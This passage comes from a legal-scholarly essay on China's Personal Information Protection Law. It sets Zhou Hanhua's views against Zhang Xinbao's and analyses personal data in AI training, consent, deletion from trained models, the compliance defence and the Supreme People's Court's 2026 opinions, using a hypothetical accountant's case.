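Other scholars had written a complete bill before Zhang and Ge. In 2003 the State Council Informatization Office commissioned a CASS team that included Zhou. The team finished an expert draft in 2005 and published its research in three volumes in 2006. Zhou told DigiChina that the effort then stalled because a 2008 reorganisation moved the work to a bureau inside a ministry, and because the technologies that later made the problem urgent were still new.

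The website NPC Observer, which follows the national legislature, lists the General Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and the Legislative Affairs Commission as the law's principal drafters on its page *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Zhou's article discusses a consultation draft that the Legislative Affairs Commission circulated before May 2020. That draft used the word "handler" and counted collection as part of handling. The bill by Zhang and Ge also treated collection as a form of processing, but so did the GDPR.

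NPC Observer lists official bodies and documents, not the scholars whom the drafters consulted. DigiChina describes Zhou as an expert involved in both the earlier and the later process, but there is no comparable evidence for Zhang. VIAF lists a book edition of the expert draft, with the authors' reasons for its provisions, and a commentary on the enacted law. These books show that Zhang tried to shape the law and later explained it. He may also have attended consultation meetings, but neither book proves that.

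### Zhou Hanhua's public law argument

Two months before the final vote on the Civil Code, scholars were still arguing about whether it should cover personal information. Zhou thought the civil law drafters were wrong to treat a person's name and likeness as full rights but biometric data, which can identify someone more reliably, as a mere interest. Zhou also objected that they gave people powers of consent, correction and deletion without recognising an underlying right.

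Zhou argues that privacy law and data protection law place duties on different parties. Everyone must respect another person's privacy, but it would be absurd to require everyone to get consent before collecting personal information, since people form impressions of each other whenever they meet. Data protection law makes sense only against organisations that process data systematically. The remedies also differ. A tort claimant usually has to prove harm, which is difficult after a data leak, while a regulator can punish a breach before anyone has suffered a loss. Civil liability is also a weak remedy against a government department.

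Zhou concluded that control over personal information is a new right in public law, the law governing the state's powers and duties, and that a special statute should create it. He thought the Civil Code should deal mainly with compensation. He accepted that control has limits, because people tend to click "agree" when faced with complicated notices. He therefore also wanted the law to give companies their own reasons to protect data.

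Zhang's bill agrees with much of this. It places duties only on businesses and government departments, and allows fines without proof of harm. But article 12 bases the rules on respect for people's personality rights and interests, the civil law foundation that Zhou rejected. Zhang developed this view in a 2021 article in *Peking University Law Journal*. He separated underlying interests, such as dignity and the safety of person and property, from the rights that protect them, such as consent, access and deletion. On this view, Zhou's powers of control are tools for protecting interests people already have.

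Scholars still disagree about which view the PIPL supports. In *个人信息权的体系化解释* ("A systematic interpretation of the right to personal information"), Wang Qinghua (2022) reads it as creating a new public law right that works alongside the Civil Code. The legislature added "on the basis of the Constitution" in the third draft, which may favour this reading, but Zhang Xiang (2022) points out in *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成* ("A constitutional justification of the right to personal information") that the legislative materials do not fully explain the change. Article 69, however, is a tort rule and protects "rights and interests", the broader phrase that Zhang Xinbao used. It helps with Zhou's concern about proving fault, but a person whose data leaks without causing provable harm cannot claim damages under it and must rely on the regulator.

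## The 2024 article on personal information in AI training data

The PIPL had been in force for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The law works best for a company that collects data about its customers for a known purpose, keeps the data in a database and can find one person's record on request. The developer of a generative AI model instead gathers huge amounts of text from websites, books and often its own users' conversations. Software then adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called parameters, until the model predicts that text well. The finished model contains no file on anyone, but it can sometimes repeat a fact about a person from the text.

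### Why training strains the PIPL

Article 6 of the PIPL requires a handler to have a clear and reasonable purpose and to collect only the minimum it needs for that purpose. A general-purpose model may be used to draft contracts or tutor children, so its developer can hardly say in advance what the minimum is. Getting consent is even harder, because the developer has no contact with most of the people whose names appear on the web. Li (2026) reported in *当AI吞下海量个人数据 隐私保护遇上新考题* ("As AI swallows masses of personal data, privacy protection faces a new test") that Gai Weilin, a manager at Chang'an Communication Technology, told a forum in Jinan on 15 September 2026 that asking everyone individually was unrealistic. Gai added that the separate consent the law requires for sensitive information was even harder to get.

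Because the PIPL lacks the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground, a developer in China depends mainly on consent or on article 13's exception for information that is already public.

Conversations with chatbots add to the problem. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Boom Raises the Stakes for Personal Data Protection* (2026). About a quarter of them were 19 or younger, and the PIPL treats all personal information of children under 14 as sensitive. Yu Quan, Alipay's director of data security, said in Jinan that people often give chatbots information about themselves without noticing.

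### Zhang's argument

Zhang addressed these difficulties in an article in the sixth issue of *China Legal Science* for 2024, a journal he has edited. He starts from the position that the law should encourage and support innovation. Service providers need personal information to train their models, so he would interpret the PIPL somewhat loosely at the training stage, or make exceptions to it.

Zhang first discusses public information. Article 27 of the PIPL lets a handler use information that a person has published, or that has otherwise lawfully become public, within a "reasonable scope" unless the person expressly refuses. If the use would have a major effect on the person's rights, the handler needs consent. The official first draft of the law tied such use to the purpose of the original disclosure. The final law dropped that wording, but the purpose still helps a court decide what is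 reasonable. Zhang would read it broadly enough to cover training.

Zhang would still require consent for information that is not public. But he would relax purpose limitation, the rule that a handler must keep to the purpose it announced, and adjust the rules on notice and consent. Zhang and Ge had unsuccessfully proposed something similar for ordinary data in Article 34 of their bill.

Individuals would keep their claims against the provider, such as those for access, correction and deletion. Zhang thinks higher technical barriers have made people weaker relative to companies, so they must be able to use these claims. He accepts, however, that the technology limits what a provider can do. Providers would owe strict security duties, including technical measures, and would have to reduce the risk to individuals as far as possible. Regulators would take the lead in enforcement. If a provider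 still caused harm and the victim sued, the provider could argue that it was not at fault because it had complied with regulatory requirements, which Zhang calls the administrative compliance defence (行政合规抗辩).

The bargain in his formula of two pillars and three sides is still recognisable here, but the main distinction is now between public and non-public information. Public information can also be sensitive, as when a patient posts publicly about her cancer. His preference for regulators also brings him closer to Zhou Hanhua, who argued in 2020 that tort claims were a poor way to enforce data protection.

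Other scholars were making similar proposals. Huang (2024), in *生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制* ("Generative AI's challenges to personal information protection and the regulation of its risks"), also proposed adjusting informed consent, rewriting the rules on public information and relying on administrative regulation. An article in Beihang University's social science journal, *生成式人工智能个人信息利用的规范体系* ("A normative framework for personal information utilization in generative AI"), also supports innovation and adds layered consent and published "model cards" that describe a system. The compliance defence is the most distinctive part of Zhang's proposals.

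An article on the legal news site Law.asia about how companies should use public personal information is tagged "Zhang Xinbao". The tag gives only a name, so the article can't safely be attributed to the professor.

### A public profile

Suppose an accountant lists her jobs and qualifications on a public careers website. She also tells a developer's chatbot that she has epilepsy. The developer trains a model on both her profile and the conversation. A recruiter later asks the model about her, sees an answer that mentions her epilepsy and a job she has since removed from her profile, and drops her application.

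She published the profile so that employers could find her. On a narrow reading, that purpose covers recruiters who visit the site but not a developer that copies the page to train a model. On Zhang's broad reading, she wanted the public to know about her career, so the developer may train on the profile without asking. She can still refuse, but only if she knows that the developer has her data.

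Several scholars would restrict the developer more than Zhang does. Zhao Jingwu (2024), in *已公开个人信息合理使用的解释方式与司法认定* ("Interpreting and judging the reasonable use of public personal information"), considers it a logical error to assume that public information deserves weaker protection than other information. He wants courts to start with the PIPL's general principles, such as good faith and necessity, and then look at the purpose and method of the processing. He was writing about automated scoring and recommendation some months before Zhang's article appeared, but his objection also applies to AI training.

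*论相对公开个人信息的合理使用* ("On the fair use of relatively public personal information"), an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, argues that much information is only "relatively" public, because a person who shares it in one setting does not expect it to turn up in another. The article proposes checking whether the information lawfully became public in this limited sense, whether the handler has to notify the person, and how far the processing may go. Zhao Zubin (2025), in *已公开个人信息在合理范围内处理的规范逻辑与实践因应* ("Processing public personal information within a reasonable scope"), would use a proportionality test. Under that test, a court could ask whether the developer needed the accountant's name at all, since a model can learn what accountants do from profiles without names.

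These objections are reasonable if the purpose of disclosure is read broadly. If that purpose includes training in general, "reasonable scope" excludes very little, because a general-purpose model can make some use of almost any web page.

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published opinions on AI disputes in 24 articles. Sarah Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the opinions are a policy document to guide judges in applying existing law, and that China still has no general AI statute. Under article 6, training a model on lawfully public personal information generally does not infringe anyone's rights if the developer stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. The developer still needs consent if the effect on the person is major.

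To decide what is reasonable, judges look at whether the processing is necessary and suitable for the model's function, how sensitive the information is and what effect it may have. They also consider the setting in which the person disclosed it and the uses the person could reasonably expect. The court's newspaper gave this list in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) ("Technology is no exemption card; AI providers must bear more social responsibility").

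The general rule therefore favours Zhang's result, while the last two factors are close to what his critics wanted. The accountant would probably lose a claim about training on her career history, because it is not sensitive and she showed it to strangers. Her claim about the answer to the recruiter is stronger, because losing a job opportunity is arguably a major effect. The similarity to Zhang's article is only weak evidence that he influenced the court, because article 6 largely restates article 27 of the PIPL and the court's newspaper mentions consultations with experts without naming them.

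The court also set limits on uses that a broad reading of "public" might have allowed. According to Lv (2026), in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, using someone's voice as training data to produce a recognisable imitation without consent infringes that person's rights. So does using AI to infer private facts about a particular person from public phone numbers, online accounts and social media, if the result disturbs the peace of their private life. Shao Hua, a security director at the video company Kuaishou, similarly warned in Jinan that pieces of information that seem harmless separately can reveal sensitive information once a model combines them.

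### A private conversation

The accountant's epilepsy is medical information, so the PIPL requires separate consent before the developer can process it. Zhang keeps the consent requirement for non-public data, but a loose approach to purpose could let a general notice about "improving our services" cover training. This is reasonable for a remark about the weather, but when the remark is about epilepsy, it is hard to reconcile with his own formula, which calls for stronger protection of sensitive information.

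*人工智能时代个人数据保护的困境与出路* ("Protecting personal data in the AI age: difficulties and ways out") directly defends purpose limitation. It argues that if this rule loses its effect, other rules fail too, because nobody can say what data are necessary for an unstated purpose, and a person can't bargain fairly over data without knowing what the company will do with them. The article accepts that a company need not announce every step of its processing, but argues that the company should disclose model training, user profiling and personalised services as separate purposes, with the risks of each.

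That would take a developer little effort with its own users, because it can already ask them on screen and leave out the conversations of anyone who says no. The impossibility of contacting millions of strangers is a good reason for flexibility about public web pages, but a poor reason to loosen consent for the use of chat logs. Wang Limei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, raised a harder case in Jinan. An AI agent keeps breaking its original task into new ones, so the permission a user gave at the start may not cover what the agent does later.

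Chinese authorities have shown more interest in clarifying the consent rules than in relaxing them. On 17 June 2026 the national committee for information security standards published a draft revision of the personal information security specification, GB/T 35273. The standard is not binding, but companies and regulators use it as a benchmark for compliance with the PIPL. *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection* (Li and Zhou, 2026) describes a new chapter on choosing a legal ground for collecting data, an appendix of worked scenarios and new requirements on AI governance. Consent remains the general rule, with exceptions such as performing a contract, managing staff and carrying out statutory duties. These three exceptions would not easily cover training a general-purpose model on a conversation about epilepsy.

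The Supreme People's Court's broader statements could support either side. In 2025 it publicised a dispute between a user surnamed Luo and the operator of two English-learning apps. The court described personal information as closely tied to people's vital interests and integral to the digital economy, according to China Daily's *SPC emphasizes need to protect personal information* (2025).

### Deletion from a trained model

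The accountant now asks the developer to delete both facts. The developer can remove them from its stored training files, but they will remain in the model. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at CASS, told the Jinan forum that information is very hard to erase once training has absorbed it into a model's parameters. Li reported that the model may still reproduce the information after the developer has deleted the original data, and Zhi said this obstructs the legal right to deletion.

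If deletion is technically difficult, Article 47 of the PIPL requires the handler to stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures. This is workable for a database, where an engineer can lock one record. But the parameters that let a model repeat the accountant's medical history also help it produce unrelated answers, so Article 47, read strictly, might require the developer to switch the model off.

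Zhang's acceptance of technical limits avoids that result. The developer could filter out answers about the accountant's health and leave her data out of the next model it trains. A filter only hides the information, though, so a differently worded question may still reveal it.

If technical limits can restrict a legal claim, there is also a risk that a developer that never planned for deletion will cite its own design as the reason it cannot comply. Zhang's strict security duties are the natural answer, if they apply before training begins. Yu made a similar suggestion in Jinan, saying that companies should decide at the design stage which conversations they may keep.

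### The compliance defence and who bears the loss

An accountant who loses her job after an AI model's output mentions her epilepsy could sue the developer. Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) presumes fault, but she would still have to show that the developer's handling of her information caused her harm. This may be difficult if the developer says that the output about her epilepsy was only a guess.

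If she succeeds, the developer can use the compliance defence to rebut the presumption. Chinese regulators already require algorithm filings, security assessments and content labels, and newer rules provide for compliance audits. The developer produces its records and argues that it did everything the regulators asked. If it trained on the medical details without separate consent, the defence fails because the developer broke the PIPL itself. If it had valid consent and its records are in order, the court may find that it was not at fault. The accountant then bears the whole loss, though she is somewhat better off than under the ordinary fault rule because the developer had to produce its records.

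How fair this is depends on how much weight courts give the records. If compliance is conclusive proof of care, a developer could ignore a leak that its own engineers had found, as long as no regulation mentioned it. If compliance is only evidence of care, the court can still ask what a careful developer would have done about a known leak. American courts, whose law Zhang studied at Syracuse, generally treat compliance with safety statutes as evidence only. That approach is easier to justify, and it still rewards developers for following the rules and spares judges from designing an AI safety system from scratch.

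In 2001 Zhang did not want a polluting factory to use its permit to escape liability to its neighbours. The compliance defence does not strictly contradict this, since Chinese law makes polluters liable without fault, while liability under article 69 depends on fault. But the accountant is in much the same position as the neighbours, and the defence could let the developer defeat her claim with its paperwork.

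The defence also depends on the quality of the regulation behind it. A recommended standard such as GB/T 35273 is easy to cite as proof of good practice. If courts accepted it as a "regulatory requirement", a text with no binding force could determine who pays. Ye Xiongbiao (2025), in *生成式人工智能背景下的个人信息保护* ("Personal information protection in the context of generative artificial intelligence"), argues that the existing theory and rules on personal information are hard to apply to generative AI, and wants the state to use its coercive power to control how designers, developers and providers process data. Stronger regulation of that kind would make the defence more acceptable, because developers would have to do more to qualify for it.

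The 2026 opinions are cautious about liability too. Article 3 makes ordinary fault the default in AI cases unless a statute provides for presumed fault or liability without fault. People's Daily (2026) reported in *最高法：平衡保护个人信息权益与人工智能产业发展* ("Top court: balancing personal information rights and the development of the AI industry") that the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation with heavy liability while the industry is young. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told CCTV News that fears of holding back the industry had caused the most argument during drafting (*新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*, "AI disputes now have a yardstick", 2026).

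Article 69 is one of the statutory exceptions to the default rule, so its presumption of fault still applies. Zhu Xiaofeng's *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* ("Liability for AI-generated incorrect personal information", 2026) proposed the same division for false information generated by a model, with presumed fault for personal information handlers and ordinary fault for everyone else.

In deciding fault, the court looks more at the developer's actual position than at its paperwork. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译* ("Translating the rules"), lists factors that include the system's autonomy and transparency, its potential risks and whether prevention was technically possible. Regulatory compliance is not on his list, but the list is open-ended, and a developer's safeguards and records would clearly be relevant. According to the court's newspaper, the adjudication committee said during the drafting that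 judges should curb developers' drive for profit and push them to take more responsibility for safety. Courts can therefore consider compliance as evidence, but they are unlikely to treat it as enough on its own to rule out fault.

Developers have also gained protection from claims that a model's output infringes someone's reputation or privacy. The provider can avoid paying compensation if it acts promptly after the victim notifies it. Lv reported that Si Yanli, an official in the court's research office, justified the rule by saying that providers can't review every answer or foresee what users will type. The rule would not help the accountant, because the recruiter had rejected her before she knew there was anything to report. She would do better to base her claim on the handling of personal information and rely on article 69. The developer would argue that the case is about output and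 that the notice rule applies.

In November 2026, five years after the PIPL took effect, experts cited by Legal Daily were still asking for clearer rules on the elements of liability, the burden of proof and the calculation of damages. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* ("Damages for infringement by generative AI service providers"), argues that awards should be modest, because the provider is usually only negligent and few people see a given answer. He would normally exclude damages for distress and for further losses that result from the output spreading. On that view, the accountant might recover nothing for the lost job, even from a developer that had failed to prove its compliance.
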